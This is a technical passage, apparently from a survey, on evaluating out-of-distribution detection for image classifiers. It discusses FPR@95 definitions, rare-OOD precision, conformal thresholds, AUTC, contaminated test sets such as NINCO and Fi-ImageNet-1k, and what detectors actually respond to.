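Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers count ID inputs as positive, some count OOD inputs as positive, and some do not state which they use. They list Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper in the first group, while Zhang and colleagues cite the same paper as their precedent for counting OOD inputs as positive.

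Papers still define FPR@95 differently, including two from May 2026. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines it as the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID. *GOLD* (2025), which proposes a detector for graphs, gives both definitions in one paragraph. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, counts OOD inputs as positive but measures the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Read literally, that definition always gives 5%. Published FPR@95 values can therefore be compared only after checking each paper's definition, and sometimes its code.

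### When out-of-distribution inputs are rare

Test sets often contain ID and OOD images in similar numbers, but in many deployments nearly every input is ID. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 inputs a system receives are OOD, its threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs, and its FPR@95 is 20%.

- The detector flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs.
- It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ID inputs, which makes 4,995 false alarms.
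- Of the 5,075 alarms, 80 are genuine, or about 1.6%.

If the same detector ran on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, it would raise 50 false alarms and 800 genuine ones, and 94% of its alarms would be genuine. Its AUROC and FPR@95 would be the same in both settings, because AUROC always compares one input of each kind, and FPR@95 depends only on rates within each class. The share of genuine alarms also depends on the proportion of OOD inputs, π:

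$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, d}{\pi\, d + (1-\pi)\, f}$$

Here d is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches and f the share of ID inputs that it flags. With π = 0.001 and f = 0.05, even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would have a precision of only 2%, mainly because the 95% threshold flags 5% of the 99,900 ID inputs. To catch 80 OOD inputs and have at least half of its alarms be genuine, a detector could flag at most 80 ID inputs, or 0.08%. Thresholds that strict cover less than a thousandth of the range of f over which AUROC averages.

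*What Information Matters?* and *GOLD* both warn that AUROC can be too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, and recommend AUPR for such cases. AUPR does distinguish the two detectors in the earlier example. When ID and OOD inputs are equally common, AUPR-out is about 95% for Detector A and 76% for Detector B. When one input in a thousand is OOD, A still has 90%, but B falls to 0.5%. At that rate, Detector B flags 9,990 ID inputs out of 100,000 total inputs before it reaches the first OOD input.

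The drop from 76% to 0.5% also shows that an AUPR value applies only to the mix of inputs in the test, which is the metric's weakness. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR-out roughly equal to the share of OOD inputs. With OpenOOD's 45,000 ID test images for ImageNet-1K, that share is 52% for SSB-hard but only 12% for the much smaller NINCO. An AUPR-out of 50% would therefore be slightly worse than random guessing on SSB-hard but much better than it on NINCO.

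*OpenMIBOOD* combines AUPR-in and AUPR-out into one number with a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. This balances the two classes, but the result still depends on the ratio of in-distribution to OOD inputs in the test set. Cai and colleagues instead report AUPR separately for each share of OOD inputs they test. An engineer who doesn't know how often OOD inputs will occur could do the same for several plausible rates by applying the precision formula to the detector's error rates from an ordinary benchmark.

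### Choosing a threshold before deployment

Engineers may have to reset the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, whenever they retrain the network. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) reports that the scores of ID inputs shifted markedly between training runs, and proposes a majority vote over five independently trained networks.

A threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs can be set in advance, but one that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of them. A benchmark that calculates this second version of FPR@95 separately for each OOD dataset therefore uses a different threshold for each one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a deployed system has only one threshold, which can't be adjusted for each new kind of outlier.

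Even an ID-based threshold is an estimate from a finite sample. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply conformal prediction, a group of methods that use held-out data to give statistical guarantees. If an engineer sets a threshold on n held-out inputs to flag a share τ of ID inputs, the true false-alarm rate varies with the sample according to a known distribution:

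$$f \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\,\tau \rfloor$$

They checked this on 53 held-out sets of 10,000 spare house-number images each, and the observed rates closely followed the formula.

OpenOOD reserves 1,000 ID images for tuning on CIFAR. With n = 1,000 and a target of 5%, the formula gives a true rate between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95 samples out of 100, or about 3,700 to 6,400 false alarms in the example with 100,000 inputs. Stricter targets need much more data. If the target is 0.1%, the lowest score among the 1,000 images alone sets the threshold, and there is about a one in seven chance that the true rate is more than double the target.

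Novello and colleagues use the same reasoning to correct AUROC downwards, so that the corrected score is unlikely to be too high because of a lucky choice of ID test images. At 99% confidence, the correction lowers AUROC by roughly one to two points on OpenOOD. On the near sets of CIFAR-10, AUROC falls from 90.70% to 89.69% for nearest-neighbour distance and from 87.68% to 86.56% for MSP. They point out that leading methods often differ by less than a point. But the correction lowers every detector's score by a similar amount, and the detectors are tested on the same images, so it matters more for claims about absolute performance, as in a safety certification, than for rankings.

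These guarantees hold only if later ID inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and covariate shift breaks that condition. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. They then measured false alarms, meaning rejections of images that the network had classified correctly. MSP's false alarm rate was 18% on ImageNet and 53.6% on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of ImageNet images. For energy, the rate rose from 19.3% to 67.4%.

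AUROC and FPR@95 also do not take into account whether the network classifies the accepted inputs correctly, which is the subject of risk-coverage metrics.

### One threshold, several kinds of outlier

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues examined what a single threshold does in practice by comparing two detectors on CIFAR-10 networks: ODIN, and SNGP, which trains a network to preserve distances between inputs in its features. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images and kept it for three OOD datasets, including LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The table gives percentages, and the bottom row is the unweighted average of the three datasets.

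| OOD dataset | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: OOD accepted | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.11 | 4.30 | 97.38 | 14.11 |
| LSUN | 97.89 | 11.40 | 99.09 | 5.02 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.90 | 50.92 | 99.06 | 4.95 |
| Average | 95.63 | 22.21 | 98.51 | 8.03 |

ODIN's average of 22% is far from its result on any of the three datasets. It would accept about one in twenty outliers resembling Tiny ImageNet and half of those resembling house numbers. SNGP has the better average, but on Tiny ImageNet it accepts more than three times as many OOD images as ODIN. It is hard to tell from ODIN's average AUROC of nearly 96% that it accepts half the images in one dataset.

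An average also depends on arbitrary weights. OpenOOD gives every dataset in a group the same weight, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which has eight times as many images. Pooling the images instead would make SSB-hard dominate the average. Neither choice reflects how often each kind of outlier will appear in a particular deployment. For a safety case, the score on the worst dataset may be more informative than the mean.

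Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried a second threshold, using CIFAR-100 as a sample of outliers. They set it so that the detector accepted CIFAR-100 images as often as it rejected CIFAR-10 images. For ODIN, this reduced the share of house numbers accepted from 51% to 17%, but raised false alarms on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 19.6%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were OOD and resembled the house numbers, the new threshold would catch 34 more of them and raise about 14,600 more false alarms, or about 430 for each extra outlier caught. The original threshold would then be better unless missing an outlier were more than 430 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the inputs were OOD, the new threshold would catch more than two extra outliers for every extra false alarm.

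*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, compares detectors by AUROC, false-alarm rate and the delay before an alarm. On its simpler anomalies, the same few detectors do best on all three measures. On harder ones, the best detectors differ by measure, so here too a developer has to decide which measure matters most.

### A metric based on the threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a good detector should also leave a wide gap between ID and OOD scores. If all ID inputs score just below 0.5 and all OOD inputs score just above it, AUROC is 100%, but a small error in the threshold makes the detector misclassify many inputs. AUROC is also 100% if all ID inputs score near 0 and all OOD inputs score near 1, but then almost any threshold works.

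They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning OOD. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, they plot the share of ID inputs flagged (FPR) and the share of OOD inputs accepted (FNR), and average the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2}$$

A perfect detector with complete separation gets 0, and an uninformative one gets 0.5.

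The formula has a simpler form. The area under the FPR curve equals the mean score of the ID inputs, and the area under the FNR curve equals one minus the mean score of the OOD inputs. AUTC therefore depends only on the difference between the two means:

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (\bar{S}_{\text{OOD}} - \bar{S}_{\text{ID}})\right)$$

This makes AUTC a poor guide to how many mistakes a detector makes. Suppose one detector gives every ID input a score of 0.49 and every OOD input 0.51. A threshold of 0.50 separates them perfectly, but the detector's AUTC is 0.49, almost as bad as guessing. Another detector gives 80% of ID inputs a score of 0 and the rest 1, and does the reverse for OOD inputs. It misclassifies 20% of each class at any threshold between 0 and 1, yet its AUTC is lower, and so better, at 0.20.

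The same thing happened in the comparison of ODIN and SNGP. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC, at 26.4% against 33.6% (lower is better), although its AUROC is worse and it accepts three times as many OOD images as ODIN at the 95% threshold. Its AUTC is better because its ID scores are concentrated near 0.

Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. Stretching 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1 would improve the first detector's AUTC from 0.49 to 0 without changing which decisions it can make. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats scores as equivalent when rescaling leaves AUROC and FPR the same, and by that standard AUTC gives different results for equivalent scores. The problem is greatest for energy and distance scores, which don't naturally fall between 0 and 1.

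Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge the effect of rescaling. They add that AUTC weights both kinds of error equally and penalises scores that express a well-calibrated probability of being OOD. They leave open whether wider separation makes detection more reliable on new outliers. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR@95 because the choice of threshold is critical in real applications. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend reporting both error rates at one threshold, set without the test outliers and kept the same for every OOD dataset. This addresses the concern about thresholds without relying on AUTC.

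## Are the test images really out of distribution?

AUROC and FPR@95 both rely on labels that mark each test image as ID or OOD. When a detector accepts an image from an OOD set, the benchmark counts an error, even if the image shows something the network learned to recognise. Suppose the airplane photograph in the cat-dog network's test set has a dog on the runway. The network confidently answers "dog", the detector accepts the image, and the score gets worse.

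OOD test sets for ImageNet often contain images of ImageNet objects, because its 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD test sets. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any ImageNet class, even in the background, and they left out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images containing an ImageNet-class object |
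|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images per set, sampling error is at most about five percentage points, far too small to explain the highest figures. SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet, so the problem also affects a benchmark intended to standardise the field.

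ID contamination can be categorical or incidental. Categorical contamination occurs when a whole class in the OOD set belongs to an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places belongs to "hay" in ImageNet. Incidental contamination occurs when the OOD class is acceptable but an individual picture also shows an ImageNet object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

Comparing class names removes only some of the categorical cases. Earlier researchers had dropped four classes from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but 20% of the remaining images showed ImageNet objects, such as the zebras in many pictures from the "striped" class. An overlap can also be missing from WordNet, which lists neither "police dog" nor "German shepherd" as a kind of the other, even though most pictures of police dogs show German shepherds.

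### What contamination does to the scores

Imagine a detector that rejects every image without an ImageNet object and treats an image with one like any other ID image. At the usual threshold it accepts 95% of ID images, so on Places it would score

$$\text{FPR@95} = 0.95 \times 59.5\% = 56.5\%$$

without accepting a single image that is truly OOD. On the iNaturalist plants, the same detector would score 2.4%. AUROC has a similar ceiling. On SSB-hard, the detector would rank the clean 58.4% of images correctly every time and the contaminated 41.6% correctly half the time, which gives 79.2%.

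Real detectors can do better than this on Places, but only by wrongly rejecting images that contain ImageNet objects. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a large pretrained network. The best FPR@95 was 25.3% on the full Places set and 9.2% on a sample without contaminated images. Together with the audit, these figures imply that the best detector on the full set rejected at least about 64% of the images that contain an ImageNet object, and the benchmark counted those rejections as successes.

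Contamination therefore penalises stronger networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class. Its MSP was high enough for the detector to accept the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. A ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey", but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image, which the benchmark counts as correct.

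Cleaning the test sets can also change the gap between detectors. With the vision transformer, removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, FPR@95 fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contaminated images had made the advantage of Mahalanobis distance over MSP look smaller than it was.

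### NINCO: a test set checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the images in their test set by hand, because an automatic filter good enough to clean a difficult test set would already be a solution to the detection problem. The test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and the rest come from the web or from collections of food, scenes and household objects.

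They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications, and excluded it if it fit any of the names listed for an ImageNet class. Sumatran orangutans were excluded because ImageNet's class lists "orangutan" as a name, even though its scientific name is that of the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals passed this check because they are not sea lions.

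They then looked at every image and removed it if an ImageNet object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. Since 1,000 classes are hard to remember, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each image. This makes the check more thorough, but people may still have missed objects that weren't among those predictions.

Results for each class show failures that an average would hide. The detector with the best average FPR@95 combined a pretrained vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance. It accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it classified as bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class.

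### Tests that are too easy

A test set can have the opposite fault, being too easy, if its images differ from the ID images in some way unrelated to their content. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so researchers have to shrink ordinary photographs to use them as outliers. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, pointed out that resizing had made some popular test sets too easy by leaving artefacts in the images. A detector can pick out these images by the artefacts without responding to the objects shown.

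Removing ID objects by hand doesn't solve this problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that most images in NINCO and in ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set, were collected differently from ImageNet's. Differences in how they look could still help a detector tell them apart from ImageNet images.

Very easy images are useful if a benchmark reports results on them separately. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 "unit tests" from synthetic images, including plain black ones like those from a failed camera. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. On a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. Mahalanobis distance failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of the 26 networks tested, although with some of those networks it was among the better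 methods on natural photographs.

### Who decides how difficult the test is?

Designers can also make a test difficult on purpose, but the difficulty may then apply mainly to one network. ImageNet-O's designers, for example, selected its 2,000 images to fool one ResNet-50. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, later tested 525 networks on it with MSP, and the ResNet-50 did worst.

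For their own benchmark, which grades difficulty separately for each network and score, Galil and colleagues take the OOD classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the standard 1,000 classes, after removing classes that overlap by name or meaning. For each remaining class y, they calculate the average score κ that the detector gives to 150 images:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in y} \kappa(x)$$

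A class with a high average is hard to detect because the network responds to it much as it does to the classes it was trained on. The benchmark sorts the classes by this average and selects eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10). The final test uses 50 other images from each class.

Detection got worse at each level for all the networks and fell to near chance at level 10. Some of the hardest classes are hard for every network. The viceroy butterfly looks so much like the monarch, an ImageNet class, that all 525 networks labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. But most OOD classes appeared at each level for at least one network, so difficulty usually depends on the network as well as the images.

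The near-chance result is partly a product of the design, since level 10 contains the classes on which the detector already gave its highest scores. Contamination probably contributes too, because 38.2% of the images sampled from this collection (COOD in the audit table) showed an ImageNet object. High confidence is appropriate for such images, so sorting by confidence would tend to move them into the hardest levels. The level 10 scores therefore do not reliably estimate how well networks can detect new classes that merely look familiar.

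### Is there a boundary at all?

Whether a viceroy butterfly should count as OOD depends on the user. A biologist may need to distinguish it from a monarch, while someone using a photo-sorting app may not. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare this problem to the sorites paradox. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. They argue that no exact amount of difference makes an image OOD either, and that researchers should design benchmarks to measure the amount of difference instead of debating the label.

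To do this, they use CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and learn a rotation of its features that puts information about content in one half and appearance in the other. For each of 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images, they measure how far each half is from similar images in the standard ImageNet training classes. They then sort the images into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, which gives a grid of 64 groups.

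For most of the eight detectors tested on a ResNet-50, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. MSP gained about 5.6 points per level of shift. A benchmark designer can therefore make the same detector look excellent or poor by choosing OOD images with a larger or smaller semantic shift.

The grid still depends on CLIP, and Long and colleagues assume that CLIP's training covered all the relevant material and that it can measure similarity fairly. Their separation of content from appearance is also incomplete. The correct ImageNet class could still be predicted from the half meant for appearance 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. A developer who uses the grid must still decide at which level the system should start flagging images.

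In another paper, which they revised in 2026, the same four researchers propose a firmer boundary, based on what a network can learn from its labels. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, start with a linear classifier whose k classes are Gaussian clouds with means μ₁ to μ_k. The directions that separate the classes form the space

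$$\mathcal{S} = \operatorname{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\ldots,\;\mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

They prove that, under mild assumptions, training removes the classifier's sensitivity to every direction outside S. If a new class differs from a known one only in those directions, the classifier's outputs for the two have the same distribution, so no score computed from the outputs can tell the classes apart. Their extension to nonlinear networks needs stronger assumptions, and they present it as a conceptual guide.

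In one experiment with pictures of dogs, a ResNet-50 learned 100 breeds as a single "dog" class, together with 99 classes of other things. Another ResNet-50 learned the 100 breeds as separate classes. Both were then tested on detecting 26 new breeds. For the network with one dog class, all 15 detection methods had an AUROC between 50% and 53%. For the network with separate breeds, most methods exceeded 70%, and MSP reached 74%.

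The two networks had also seen different non-dog images. Long and colleagues avoided that difference in a further experiment by training two networks on the same pictures, which showed 300 kinds of object in five visual styles. One network learned to name the object and the other to name the style. With MSP, AUROC for detecting new objects was 75.1% for the first network and 51.4% for the second.

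Benchmark designers should therefore test differences that the training labels require the network to distinguish. A new dog breed is a reasonable test for a network trained on ImageNet, which has classes for more than 100 breeds, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has a single "dog" class. The CIFAR-10 network should still label the new breed "dog", so the label rule also treats it as ID.

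Long and colleagues also propose auditing existing benchmarks by training a linear classifier on the network's features to separate ID from OOD images. They use half of the OOD images for training. On SSB-hard, this classifier had an AUROC of 96.8%, while the best of ten ordinary detectors had 77.2%. They conclude that detectors are missing differences already present in the features and that SSB-hard deserves more research.

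The contamination audit suggests another explanation. A detector that perfectly detected whether an image contains an ImageNet object would reach only about 79% on SSB-hard, close to the best detector's score. To reach 96.8%, the probe must also separate many SSB-hard images that do contain ImageNet objects from the in-distribution images. It may have learned only what distinguishes the two collections, as the two-class network in Shafaei and colleagues' experiment did.

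### OOD images among ImageNet's own errors

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues proposed a benchmark that avoids differences between collections by taking its OOD images from ImageNet itself. Some ImageNet validation images are mislabeled and show something outside all 1,000 classes. One image labeled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

They started from ReImageNet, whose annotators had rechecked all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. Two new annotators independently examined each of these, with access to a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, and examples of similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. The annotators admitted an image only if they agreed on a specific label outside ImageNet.

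The result, Fi-ImageNet-1k, has 655 images of 522 different things. Of the other candidates, 962 showed an ImageNet class and 980 remained ambiguous. Even trained annotators often disagree about which images are OOD. The earlier annotators had explicitly marked 474 candidates as showing no ImageNet class, but the new ones found an ImageNet object in 197 (42%) of them.

Detectors do badly on the 655 images. EVA02-L's best FPR@95 is 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The set's small size adds less than four points of uncertainty, so chance can't explain the gap. The table shows the lowest FPR@95 for each kind of method.

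| Method | Best model | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with a post-hoc detector | DINOv3-7B | 64.4% |
| Vision-language model, ImageNet class names only | SigLIP2-g and SigLIP-SO400M | 71.8% |
| Vision-language model with generated negative labels | SigLIP2-g | 51.3% |
| The same, with WordNet labels added | SigLIP2-g | 51.2% |
| Vision-language model given the true OOD labels | SigLIP2-g | 6.0% |

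Rozumnyi and colleagues summarise their results by saying that no method gets below 51%. That figure comes from SigLIP2-g, a model that, like CLIP, compares images with text. It has no ImageNet-specific training and uses a method called NegLabel, which adds names of things outside ImageNet as negative labels. With a(x, t) as the exponential of the similarity between image x and label t, divided by 0.01, the score is

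$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

where the t_c are the ImageNet names and the t̂_m are the negative labels. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.20 to "electric ray" and 0.25 to the negative label "Denison barb", and the other labels contribute almost nothing. The negative term is then e⁵, or about 148 times as large, and the score falls to 0.7%. Without "Denison barb" on the list, the score would be close to 100%.

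The false positive rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of negative labels. With a WordNet list selected to be unlike the ImageNet classes, SigLIP2-g had an FPR@95 of 68.9%. The rate was 51.3% when Rozumnyi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. With the 522 correct labels, which a deployed system would not have, it was 6.0%, so the model can distinguish most of these images from the ImageNet classes when given their labels.

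Even 51% may be optimistic. The length of the generated list was chosen after comparing how different lengths performed on Fi-ImageNet-1k, which is a form of tuning on the test set. GPT-5.4 also supplied evidence to the annotators, so the admitted images may overrepresent things it can name.

### Are labelling errors a fair sample of novelty?

Fi-ImageNet-1k over-represents new objects that resemble known classes. It consists of images that ImageNet's builders mistook for members of those classes, and 54.7% of them show close relatives of the original label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. The annotators also excluded anything they could not name. A deployed system will encounter many objects that are easier to recognise as new, and some that nobody can name. An FPR@95 of 65% on this set therefore does not mean that the detector would miss 65% of new objects in deployment.

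ImageNet's makers collected the training images in much the same way, so the training set probably contains similar mistakes. If it includes other fish labeled "electric ray", the network learned to accept them. The 655 images are statistically in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training data, and only the label rule makes them OOD. A detector that accepts them may be representing the training data accurately, including its errors.

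No other benchmark offers a fair sample either. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw at random from everything a system might encounter, and they chose NINCO's classes for variety and difficulty. Fi-ImageNet-1k is best suited to the narrower task of testing whether a detector notices objects that people also confuse with known classes. That may be the most relevant test for an application where such confusions are dangerous.

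### Classes the network has already seen

An image with no ID objects may still show a kind of object from the network's training data, because many networks are pretrained on a larger dataset before they learn the ID classes. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) improved near-OOD detection with networks pretrained on far more classes than the benchmark's ID set contained. The pretraining classes may have included some of the "unseen" test classes.

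The same concern applies to the graded tests of Galil and colleagues, whose OOD classes all come from ImageNet-21K. Some of the 525 networks they tested were pretrained on it. They compared otherwise identical networks and found that this pretraining improved detection. At the easier levels, it helped more than any other training method in their comparison. The gain could come from having seen the test classes or from learning better features in general.

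Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave no substantial extra benefit on the NINCO classes that overlap with it, which favours the explanation based on better features. The fur seal results also favour it, because they show that seeing a class in pretraining does not ensure that a detector will flag it later. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a "fur seal" class, correctly named 92% of the Galápagos fur seals, but the best detector, built on a network with the same kind of pretraining, accepted 98% of them as ID.

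More pretraining data doesn't guarantee better detection either. In the NINCO comparison, five networks with other kinds of large-scale pretraining, four of them based on CLIP, were among the most accurate classifiers but were surprisingly poor at detecting out-of-distribution images.

Pretraining complicates comparisons between old and new results. On NINCO, Rozumnyi and colleagues report a best FPR@95 of 59.4% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and between 16.9% and 32.0% for seven networks with extra pretraining. Those networks are also larger and newer in design, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from pretraining. Researchers can at least check whether a test class was in ImageNet-21K, but they can't do this for networks trained on huge unlabelled image collections, or for language models whose developers do not disclose the training data.

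## What do the detectors respond to?

A detector can score well on an OOD test set for the wrong reason. If all the airplanes in the cat-dog network's test set were photographed with a different camera, a detector could flag them by their colours but accept an airplane photographed with the usual camera. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to find out how often this happens. It contains pictures of new classes that otherwise look much like ImageNet's, so a detector cannot rely on unrelated differences in appearance.

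### New classes that look familiar

Yang and colleagues chose classes from ImageNet-21K because its images were collected the same way as those in the standard 1,000 classes, which limits differences in appearance. They first removed the 1,000 classes and all broader and narrower terms, since "frozen dessert", for example, would include pictures of ice cream, which is one of the 1,000. They also removed every living thing, because those categories overlap in ways that WordNet's tree doesn't record. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle but is neither above nor below "cattle" in the tree.

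A network trained on the classes "dog" and "vehicle" may have learned only to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is a familiar animal with an unusual appearance. To avoid such cases, before choosing the new classes they replaced each ImageNet class with a broader category that still separates it from the others.

Lookalikes remained, such as the viola, which people easily confuse with the violin. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand and another six reviewing the images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors. Because it leaves out living things, it cannot show how detectors handle new species.

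They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. The first three columns of results measure how well the detectors find new classes. The last measures how well they find wrong answers, and any answer for an ImageNet-OOD image counts as wrong. ViM combines features and logits, and Max-Cosine is a variant of the largest-logit score.

| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | Wrong answers, ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD |
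|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 |

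On OpenImage-O, ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points and ASH beats it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's advantage disappears, ASH falls slightly behind MSP, and the largest gain over MSP is 0.9 points, from Max-Cosine. Among the images on which the detectors disagree most, ViM tends to flag those that look like textures, and ASH tends to flag those that contain text. OpenImage-O seems to have more images that look unlike ImageNet's, which may explain why ViM and ASH do better there.

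The low scores of ReAct and the two distance methods need more cautious interpretation, because Yang and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors had recommended for ImageNet, and those may not suit all 13 networks.

### Paintings, a zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A detector of new classes should accept these images because their classes are not new. Every detector scores below 50% in the third column of results, which means that it usually rates a rendition of a known object as more likely to be new than a photograph of an unknown one.

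The renditions might simply look less like ImageNet than the new classes do. To check, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance from the closest ImageNet picture, using a network trained without labels on a different image collection. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance, calculated AUROC for each group against ImageNet, and fitted a line to the results for each dataset:

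$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{distance}$$

The intercept α is the part of the score that distance does not explain. For energy, its 95% confidence interval was 0.850 to 0.874 for ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 for ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for ViM and ReAct did not overlap either, while those for MSP did. So at similar distances, the newer detectors respond more strongly to a change of style than to a new class. The distances depend on the network used to measure them, though, and another network might have placed the paintings further away.

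Yang and colleagues show the effect more directly with a single photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed the image, the network still correctly classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked it above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. But energy ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

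They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no distribution, so no image is ID or OOD for it, and they argue that a sound detector should score about 50%. On five untrained ResNet-50s, the detectors scored near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged heavily blurred images and rated noisy images as more familiar than the originals. Part of the response to blur and noise therefore comes from the network's structure and the scoring formula. Structure and formula can't explain the results on ImageNet-R, because the detectors tended to rate those images as familiar on untrained networks and as unfamiliar on trained ones.

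### Where the small gains come from

The largest logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes in ImageNet-OOD but trails it by 2.8 points at finding wrong answers. This is odd at first sight, since an image of a new class counts as a target in both tasks. The explanation lies in the ImageNet images that the network misclassifies. For a network with accuracy a, the AUROC for new classes splits into two parts:

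$$\text{AUROC} = a\,P(S_{\text{correct}} > S_{\text{OOD}}) + (1-a)\,P(S_{\text{wrong}} > S_{\text{OOD}})$$

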